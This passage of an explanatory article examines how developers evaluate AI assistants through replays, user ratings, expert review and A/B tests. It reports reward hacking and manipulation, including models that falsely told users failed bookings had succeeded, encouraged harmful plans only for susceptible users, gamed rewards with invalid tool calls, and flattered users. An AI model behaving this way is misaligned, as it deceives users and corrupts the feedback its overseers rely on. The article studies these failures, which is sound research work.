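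Replays also gave better forecasts than hard cases. Williams and colleagues compared replays with a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For 13 kinds of disallowed content, the frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7, which is about as often as a coin toss would. The two tests differ in the same way as random samples and flagged conversations.

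Replaying conversations can also expose failures that nobody had listed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A retrospective automated audit of replayed conversations found this "calculator hacking", so OpenAI could have discovered it before the release.

However, the forecast for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The main cause appears to have been that the replay system differed from the live product. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, although they were more useful for behaviours whose rates did change.

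To catch very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the uneven sample, much like the weighting in the worked example. Replaying can't help with risks that arise only from new abilities, because people haven't used those abilities in the recorded conversations.

### Conversations that experts can't read

Developers can review real conversations only if they have the right to use them. OpenAI reviews only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data, and it first automatically removes account-linked identifiers and identifiable information. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed also exclude Temporary Chats and conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and other companies' products built on OpenAI's API. Conversations with attached files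 are missing for technical reasons.

Weighting can't correct for a group whose conversations nobody has reviewed. Suppose experts can't read 30% of conversations and the failure rate in the rest is 3.5%. If the unread conversations fail twice as often, the overall rate is about 4.6%, but the developer's estimate will still be 3.5%. Such a difference is plausible, since a company that uploads long contracts gives an assistant harder work than someone who wants a recipe.

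Where the developer can't read conversations, it may still be allowed to collect simple telemetry, such as the number of turns. In the Google study, conversations with a negative tone had about 10 turns on average, compared with about 4 for neutral ones, so a sudden rise in length could be a warning sign. To find out what went wrong, the customer's own experts could review a random sample using the developer's rubric and send back only the totals.

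Outside researchers have even less access, but they can replay public conversations to roughly check a developer's figures. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

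Developers can also have an AI model read conversations and give staff only summaries or totals. This exposes less private information and can show what people use the assistant for. But the model that writes the summaries may miss the same problems the assistant missed. It might summarise the ibuprofen conversation as "user asks about back pain and receives helpful advice", and a pharmacist would have no reason to ask for the original. A qualified person therefore still has to read a random sample of full conversations. A developer could obtain these by asking randomly selected users for permission.

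Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. A mention of a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify someone. Because a test can stay in use for years, the team can change such details before adding a conversation to the test set, while keeping what made the case difficult. Heavy rewriting may make the prompt look artificial, so it's worth asking a model whether the new version looks like a test.

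## Why users can approve of worse answers

Thumbs ratings misstate satisfaction partly because so few users vote. If every user rated every answer, the developer would know exactly how many answers users liked, but still wouldn't know how many were good.

Let q be the share of answers that are good. If users approve of a share g of the good answers and a share h of the bad ones, then:

approval = qg + (1 − q)h

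Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers are correct, and users approve of 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%. If correctness rises to 90%, approval rises by only two points, to 88%, because the change in approval equals the change in correctness multiplied by the difference between the two approval rates, which is 0.2 here. Now suppose a new version is correct only 70% of the time but is so agreeable that users approve of 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Approval rises to 93.5%, although the assistant has become worse.

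Users can approve of a bad answer because they are unable to check it or because they rate it before its consequences appear. They may also approve because it agrees with them or because they like its style. The same causes can make users reject good answers.

### Answers that users can't check, or don't

The user with back pain can't tell that the ibuprofen reply is wrong without looking it up. Many people don't look things up even when it is easy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

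Some participants checked the chatbot's answers regardless of the question, while others trusted it by default. Their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, explained this difference better than anything about the answers. A user's acceptance of an answer is therefore weak evidence that the user checked it. Participants also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it had a warm style. The stakes were low, since participants earned £0.10 per question answered, and people may take more care over a decision about their own medicine.

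Users also struggle to judge whether an assistant has saved them time, because they never see how long the work would have taken without it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. METR (2026) estimates that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to Dubach's summary of the study, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

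The slowdown is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI probably helps programmers more now than it did in early 2025.

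The gap between what people believe and what experiments measure is harder to dismiss, but there is little evidence for it. METR knows of no other study comparing survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

Self-reports also depend on the question. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. The answers differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project had little need for one.

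Even the reported gains in value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result.

### Ratings that come too early

Users can also underrate an assistant if it demands effort now and the benefits come later. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). They paid people in the United States to write two professional briefs with an assistant running on GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work for a consulting client.

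For the first brief, about half of the participants, chosen at random, used a version of the assistant that made them plan before it wrote anything. It asked them to specify their message, reader and desired outcome. It then offered possible lines of analysis and a structure, which they could edit. The others could plan, but nothing prompted them to. Everyone used the ordinary assistant for the second brief. Three days later, the researchers asked them what they had written about.

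| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Assistant that required planning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of first brief (1–4) | 2.90 | 2.99 |
| Quality of second brief (1–4) | 2.92 | 2.98 |
| Minutes spent on first brief | 16.4 | 27.8 |
| Mental workload during first brief (1–10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Remembered the topic of the first brief | 45.6% | 64.6% |
| Remembered the topic of the second brief | 38.0% | 54.4% |

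The gains in quality were small but statistically significant, with a Hedges' g of 0.29 for the first brief and 0.21 for the second. Extra time can't explain the second gain, because both groups spent about 11 minutes on that brief. Participants who had planned the first brief gave the assistant clearer instructions for the second.

Yet right after the first brief, the planning group rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale than the ordinary group did, and felt less in control. A developer who chose between the two versions by these ratings would drop the one that led to better work. The ordinary group had more daily AI users (53% against 39%), who may rate any assistant more highly, but the researchers adjusted for how often participants used AI.

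The results for memory are less certain. Of the 342 people who entered the study, 297 completed both briefs and were included in the analysis, but only 159 answered the questions three days later. Similar shares of the two groups returned, which reduces the risk of bias. The odds of remembering the first topic were about five times as high in the planning group, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 21. When the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, the odds were about three times as high. The test was also very easy, because participants passed if they could name the topic, even if they mixed up the two briefs. Passing therefore doesn't show that they remembered their arguments.

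An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, produced the quality scores in the table. As a check, pairs of crowd raters scored a random sample of the briefs on the same seven criteria, also from 1 to 4. On 107 briefs scored by both the raters and the judge, the advantage of planning the first brief was 0.44 points in the raters' scores and only 0.07 in the judge's.

The two figures use the same scale, but the judge's scores covered less of it. When the human scores for two briefs differed by one point, the judge's scores differed by only 0.375 points on average. A human gap of 0.44 should therefore correspond to a judge gap of about 0.17 (0.44 × 0.375), which is still more than twice the gap in the judge's scores. The remaining difference could be chance, because the judge's 95% interval, from −0.08 to 0.21, includes 0.17.

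Formatting may also explain part of it. The judge's scores had initially been sensitive to headings, which were more common in the planned briefs, so the researchers gave the judge plain text. The human raters saw the original formatting. But headings alone are unlikely to account for the largest gap in the human ratings, which was 1.2 points for feasibility, meaning how well the brief explained the practical steps. Both sets of scores suggest that planning helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

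### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

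The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum. They read an AI-written reply that either took their side or, like the forum, disapproved. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat with a model that did one or the other. These are the effects of the supportive replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale:

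| Participants' response | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
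| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones. The supportive replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference.

People gave higher quality ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. Developers who train or select models by these measures will therefore tend to favour flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of this fault.

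The experiments had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't separate how much participants rewarded support from how much they punished criticism. It is also uncertain whether the supportive advice was worse in the live chats. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad advice because the forum had agreed on who was at fault.

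Making the assistant sound less friendly probably wouldn't solve the problem. A warm tone had no significant effect on participants' belief that they were right or on their willingness to make amends. Labeling the reply as coming from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence. Yazan and colleagues did find an effect of warmth, but on factual questions, where a participant who doesn't know the answer has little else to judge the reply by.

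### Advice that conflicts with familiar treatment

A user may also prefer an answer that matches what doctors usually do, even when that treatment is wrong. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied this in Bangalore in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*. Doctors in India often prescribe more than guidelines recommend. In one survey the researchers cite, 61% of outpatients received an injection, although only 5–10% of cases called for one.

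Two local physicians helped the researchers write chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Each conversation had two versions with the same correct diagnosis but different treatments. One version followed medical guidelines, and the other recommended what patients often receive in practice: antibiotics for the cold, a drug to stop the diarrhoea and an injection for the headache. The researchers asked 100 adults which advice they would accept, and a majority preferred the customary treatments.

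Another 100 adults compared the customary treatments with the guideline treatments plus a short explanation. For the cold, the chatbot added that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. For the toddler, it acknowledged that a drug can stop diarrhoea quickly, but said that doctors don't recommend it for children under two. Preferences shifted towards the guideline treatments among participants with and without a university degree.

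All 200 participants worked or studied at one institution, and they judged treatment for fictional patients, so sick people might choose differently. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. Still, the result suggests that developers should find out why users gave a low rating before changing the advice. If users dislike a warning about ibuprofen, the assistant may only need to explain the reason for it.

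### Accuracy and style on Arena

On Arena, people vote between two anonymous answers, and their votes show how they weigh accuracy against style. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 votes on English-language prompts from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or reject both. An LLM, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

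The researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each answer points for its accuracy, length, formatting and other features. If one answer has x more points than the other, and the user doesn't reject both, the user chooses it with this probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

These are the estimates for a user with average tastes and an average prompt, when the two answers are otherwise alike:

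| Difference between the answers | Points (x) | Chance of choosing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| First scores 10 for accuracy, second scores 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| First scores 7 for accuracy, second scores 3 | 1.0 | 73% |
| First is longer by one standard deviation | 0.39 | 60% |
| First contains a table | 0.16 | 54% |

A longer answer can therefore beat a more accurate one. Suppose one answer scores 7 for accuracy and another scores 10, but the first is one standard deviation longer. Judging by the range of lengths in the data, that would make it roughly three times as long. It gains 0.39 points for length and loses 0.29 for accuracy, which leaves it 0.10 ahead, so the average user would choose it about 52% of the time.

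Under the scoring instructions, an answer with a 7 may contain only one minor error or unsupported claim, which a user could miss or reasonably ignore. The 57% therefore doesn't mean that users are nearly indifferent to truth, and they reacted much more strongly to serious errors. The researchers estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight at all, but this figure depends partly on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers.

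Errors by the LLM judge could also make users seem to care less about accuracy than they do. If GLM 5.2 gives a 7 to a perfect answer, a voter who likes that answer appears to accept a mistake. Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, and the two models put 81% of answers in the same band (low, medium or high), with a kappa of 0.60. But Claude Opus 4.8 gave a medium score to only 46% of the answers that GLM 5.2 had rated medium. Both judges are LLMs, so they may also share misconceptions.

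Users who prefer longer answers are not necessarily mistaken. The judge scored accuracy but not helpfulness, so users may have chosen a longer answer because it covered more of what they needed.

A site can correct a public ranking for style by estimating how many points length and formatting add, then subtracting them. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. Subtracting 0.39 points for length leaves 0.02, so the models would be nearly equal in the corrected ranking. This is fair if the extra text is padding, but unfair if it contains the warning about lisinopril. The correction also covers only features that somebody has measured, and sycophancy is harder to measure than length.

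Correcting for style can't remove an advantage that comes from selection. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with 1,000 votes, and publishes only the best result. Each version's measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of ten such results is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the published version would appear about 2.4 points better than it is. Testing the chosen version again with new votes would remove this advantage.

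### What users know better than experts

Users sometimes have good reason to disagree with experts. In Kewenig and colleagues' study, planning took an extra 11 minutes and raised the LLM judge's score for the first brief by about 0.09 points on a four-point scale. Someone with three more briefs to write that day could reasonably find such an assistant less helpful. The writers probably considered their time in their ratings, but the quality score left it out. Many participants clearly valued speed. For the second brief, 40% of participants pasted in much of the task's wording as their instructions, despite a £20 bonus for the best work.

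Users are also the best judges of their own tastes, which vary widely. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average user slightly prefers answers with tables and emoji, but 42% of users prefer answers without tables and 46% dislike emoji. For 53% of users, the best model is not the one that suits the average user best. An expert panel with one standard for style would misjudge what many users want.

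Fradkin and colleagues simulated what a service could gain by learning users' tastes. Their baseline always showed the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suited the average user best of the ten models compared. Choosing the answer that best suited the average user for each prompt beat this baseline 54% of the time. Choosing with full knowledge of the individual's tastes beat it 65% of the time, and learning those tastes from 40 votes beat it 60% of the time. The personalised choices came from models with lower average benchmark scores, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have missed the benefit.

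These gains are predicted from past votes, and no new users judged the chosen answers. The predictions also depend on a person's tastes staying the same from one prompt to the next, which the data can't confirm. For example, someone who usually likes detail may want a one-sentence answer at a pharmacy counter.

Outsiders may also lack facts that the user knows. The Reddit community read one person's account of a quarrel and couldn't know the history of the relationship. A parent in Bangalore may have a good reason to want a fast-acting treatment, such as a job that doesn't allow days off. This doesn't make the drug safe for a toddler, but a good answer would take the parent's situation into account.

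Users and experts know different things, so developers can replace a single thumbs rating with questions suited to each group. Users can say whether an answer addressed their problem, whether it was too long and whether it was worth the effort. Developers can survey them again some days later to find out how things turned out. Experts can judge whether the answer was correct and safe. Developers should keep the two sets of scores separate, because averaging them would let a friendly tone make up for a dangerous mistake. For example, a pharmacist should decide whether an answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril needs a warning, and users can help decide how to word it.

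## What happens when user approval becomes the training target

Many developers also train on user feedback, so that the next version gives more of the answers users approved of. The feedback can then stop being useful for comparing versions, even if it worked well before.

Suppose the reward a model receives in training is

reward = q + g

where q is the quality of its answers and g is everything else that wins approval, such as flattery or a cheerful ending. Among versions that nobody has trained to please users, g may vary little. If the standard deviation of q is twice that of g and the two are unrelated, the correlation between reward and quality is 2/√(2² + 1²) ≈ 0.9. Choosing the version with the highest reward is then a sensible way to find the best one.

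Training reinforces any change that raises the reward, whichever part of it rises. If a warmer tone raises g by 3 points and lowers q by 1, the reward goes up by 2 and the tone becomes more common. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) predicts that the reward will diverge from what developers want as a model approaches the highest reward it can get. Exploiting this gap is called reward hacking.

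The developer also loses a source of evidence. A 2-point rise in approval could now mean better answers or warmer, worse ones. Collecting new votes can correct for choosing a version that scored well by luck, but it doesn't help here because the new voters have the same bias toward warmth. Approval rates are therefore poor evidence of quality for any model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI's GPT-4o was in 2025.

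### Training on love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study, measured this effect in the live Meta AI chatbot, where about one message in 1,000 receives a love reaction (a heart). The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts were more closely linked to return visits. New users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, while the same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. This doesn't show that hearts make people return, since people who enjoy a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

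The team trained a small language model to predict which messages would receive a heart, using a million messages in which they had raised the share with hearts to 10%. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests.

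That figure gives only limited support for using the predictor, because nobody had trained those ten versions directly on hearts. It also shows only that the model could predict hearts, not that users gave hearts to good answers. The predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models. In all three, they gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

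| | Weight of 0 | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280, but the training that produced it changed the assistant's manner with everyone.

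The predictor held up fairly well. Its scores rose by 18% and 33%, both within the 95% intervals for the live changes (about 1–19% and 19–37%), and real people did give more hearts. But the link between hearts and a good answer weakened, and the correlation of 0.95 had never measured that link.

Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that gave hearts the most weight learned to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and answered a run of gibberish with one goodbye after another. Both versions trained on hearts ended their messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Many of those questions were only offers of further help, but the same training would discourage an assistant from asking someone with back pain what other medicines they take.

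The predictor also penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely love a message that refuses their request. Removing these refusals from its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Staff found the changes mainly by reading answers, with help from a program that rates tone. They warn that this method doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes. They saw no reward hacking in the version with a weight of 0.1, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled.

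### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour than unwanted goodbyes. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, over several rounds on positive and negative feedback from other LLMs playing users.

The simulated users wanted help with a booking, advice on a risky decision, a discussion of politics, or encouragement for harmful plans such as drug use. In the booking conversations, the tool failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to react badly when told of an error. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views when users rewarded it for doing so.

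Assuming that everyone rewards such answers is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style conversations with only 2% of users doing so. Background information about these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose users give +1 to an answer they like and −1 to one they don't, and 2% like encouragement to take a drug while 98% prefer sound advice:

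| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 1.00 |

A model earns the highest reward if it can tell susceptible users from other users. The developer sees approval rise from 98% to 100%, which looks like a small improvement for everybody. Standard tests don't detect the change either, because their prompts contain few signs of a susceptible user. On tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

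Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It also improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the therapy and political conversations, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that GPT-4o-mini failed to remove. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about success and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour,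 so the model could exploit the filter's errors to earn reward.

The study can't show how many real users would reward manipulation, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users do so. They also acknowledge that their set-up for risky decisions was unrealistic. But the model still targeted gullible users when it wasn't told outright that they were gullible, and harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

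Later work has extended these tests. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* includes simulated users who ask whether a delusional idea is true, and a summary of a past conversation shows whether each user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Unlike general tests of sycophancy, these experiments measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change.

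The same problem can occur when an LLM judge replaces users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that when a judge's criteria treat validating users and correcting them less as supportive or courteous, training can amplify this into agreement with the user. The finding applies to criteria written this way, not to every automated reward. A developer who uses a judge to reward "supportive" answers should check whether it also rewards telling users they are wrong.

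### Products that train continually on their users

Some companies now repeat the cycle of release, feedback and training many times. Meta did so with a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, developed with the explicit goal of increasing engagement.

The team trained programs to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the chat, but found the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up predictor scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common. The team therefore used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward and predicted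 user reactions only to help choose training examples.

Rewards based on annotators' preferences can fail too. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Unlike the predictor of hearts, this reward model failed to predict what users would do. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets, as a warning. Engagement rose again in later versions, but one failure is weak evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%. The limit also doesn't measure whether more engagement is good for users.

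Coding assistants have signals that are harder to raise with a cheerful tone. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

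0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated, but the result fits this logic. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate alone would have made the improvement look much larger than it was.

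Cursor also retrains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an A/B test in which the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These measures are probably close to the ones used for the reward, so they are weaker evidence than an independent check of the code would be.

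The team found two cases of reward hacking. In one, its system discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make an invalid request when it was likely to fail the task. If success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid request earns 0 because the example is discarded. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

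Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that a shrinking share of replies contained edits and changed the reward. Cursor's reward had encouraged too many questions, whereas Meta's hearts had discouraged them, so developers can't assume they know in advance whether a reward will encourage or discourage a behavior.

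Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users because they are trying to get work done. This is plausible for missing code, but less so for a subtle security flaw or wrong advice about ibuprofen, which a user may never notice.

Another approach is to learn from what users correct. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers eventually kept, whether or not they had accepted the model's suggestion. An LLM shortened this code to the part the programmer had needed when the model made its suggestion. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

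Flattery can't help a model match a programmer's finished code. But programmers can leave mistakes in place, and the team deliberately kept the training examples short enough to check in seconds, so some of the rise may come from suggestions that are easier to accept. The method also needs users who can correct a bad answer, and the person with back pain wouldn't have rewritten the ibuprofen reply.

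### How well the defences work

Putting less weight on user approval reduces the gain in approval and the loss of helpfulness by roughly the same proportion. In Meta's test of hearts, the lighter weight gained about a third as many extra hearts as the heavier one and lost a little over a quarter as much helpfulness. Safety violations, however, rose by about the same amount with either weight. Han and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter rule and reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that a pleasant tone can't make up for an unhelpful answer.

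This test also doesn't show how much a separate safety reward helps, because all three versions had one. The safety reward had its own set of adversarial prompts, so it may have offered little protection on ordinary questions, where a friendly answer can leave out a warning without looking unsafe.

Removing a known bias from the reward may not be enough to fix an assistant's answers. When Nie and colleagues hid all emoji from the reward model, the average number in each answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the assistant copied the style of earlier messages. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses a different bias by separating whether users like an answer from whether they react to it. Even a perfect estimate of what users like could reward the wrong ibuprofen reply.

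Measures kept out of training can restore some independence to evaluation. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that Cursor tests its models on tasks from its engineers' own sessions. Most of these tasks come from the company's own codebase, which it keeps out of training, according to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson. Robinson also describes using thumbs ratings and comments to identify weaknesses and design harder tests and training tasks. When feedback is used this way, training rewards a flattering answer only if a task rewards flattery.

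Like Adobe's held-out conversations, Cursor's private test tasks lose some value each time the company uses them to decide whether to release a version. Releasing a version every five hours would mean about 1,750 such decisions a year, so developers who release this often need to reserve some tasks for occasional checks that don't affect routine releases.

Experts also need to read answers, because a test can count only the faults that somebody has thought of. Random samples reveal widespread habits, such as repeated goodbyes, but usually miss targeted behaviour and other rare failures. If a model misleads users only when they ask about medicines, in 2% of those conversations, and those conversations make up 1% of the total, the problem affects one conversation in 5,000.

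A better check for targeting is to give the model the same question with different user histories. For example, two users who take lisinopril might ask about ibuprofen, one who usually questions the model's advice and one who usually follows it. A pharmacist could compare the two replies, which should both warn about taking the drugs together.

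## Live tests with users and the decision to release

Before releasing a candidate version to everyone, a developer usually tries it on a small share of users. The results may conflict with those from offline tests or expert reviews, and someone then has to decide which evidence to act on.

### How an A/B test works

To test a candidate version of an assistant, a developer might select 20,000 users and randomly give each one either the candidate or the current version. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, such as age, profession and patience. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the version is the likely cause. The developer assigns versions by user instead of by conversation, so that each person sees only one version and any return visits count towards that version.

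The developer chooses what to measure and compares the averages for the two versions. If 5,000 of 10,000 people using the current version return the next day, compared with 5,150 of 10,000 using the candidate, the difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.9. The candidate probably brings more people back, but the test can't show why.

Most companies track several measures at once. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how the music service Spotify sorts them into four kinds. The examples here are for an assistant:

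| Kind of measure | What the developer wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Has it improved? | Share of users who return the next day |
| Guardrail | Can we rule out a fall larger than a set margin? | Share of users who say their problem was solved |
| Deterioration | Is there evidence that it has got worse? | Share of users whose app crashes |
| Quality | Did the experiment itself work? | Whether the two groups are the expected size |

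A guardrail is stricter than a check for deterioration. Suppose the share of users whose problem was solved falls by 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +0.6. The interval includes zero, so a deterioration check does not flag a decline. But if the developer has set a margin of 1 point, the guardrail fails, because a fall of more than 1 point is still plausible.

Tracking more success measures also raises the chance of releasing a useless update. If a developer tests five unrelated measures at the 5% level and releases the candidate when any of them improves significantly, a useless update has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of release. The usual correction is to divide the accepted 5% risk by five and test each measure at 1%.

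### Harms that averages hide

An A/B test can reveal a harm only if the developer measures something that the harm changes. If the developer measures return visits, a return visit from the person who took ibuprofen would count as a success.

A two-week test also can't reveal harm that takes two months to appear, such as kidney damage or a growing habit of consulting the assistant instead of friends. Some early enthusiasm may fade, since people can enjoy the assistant's compliments at first but tire of them by the tenth day.

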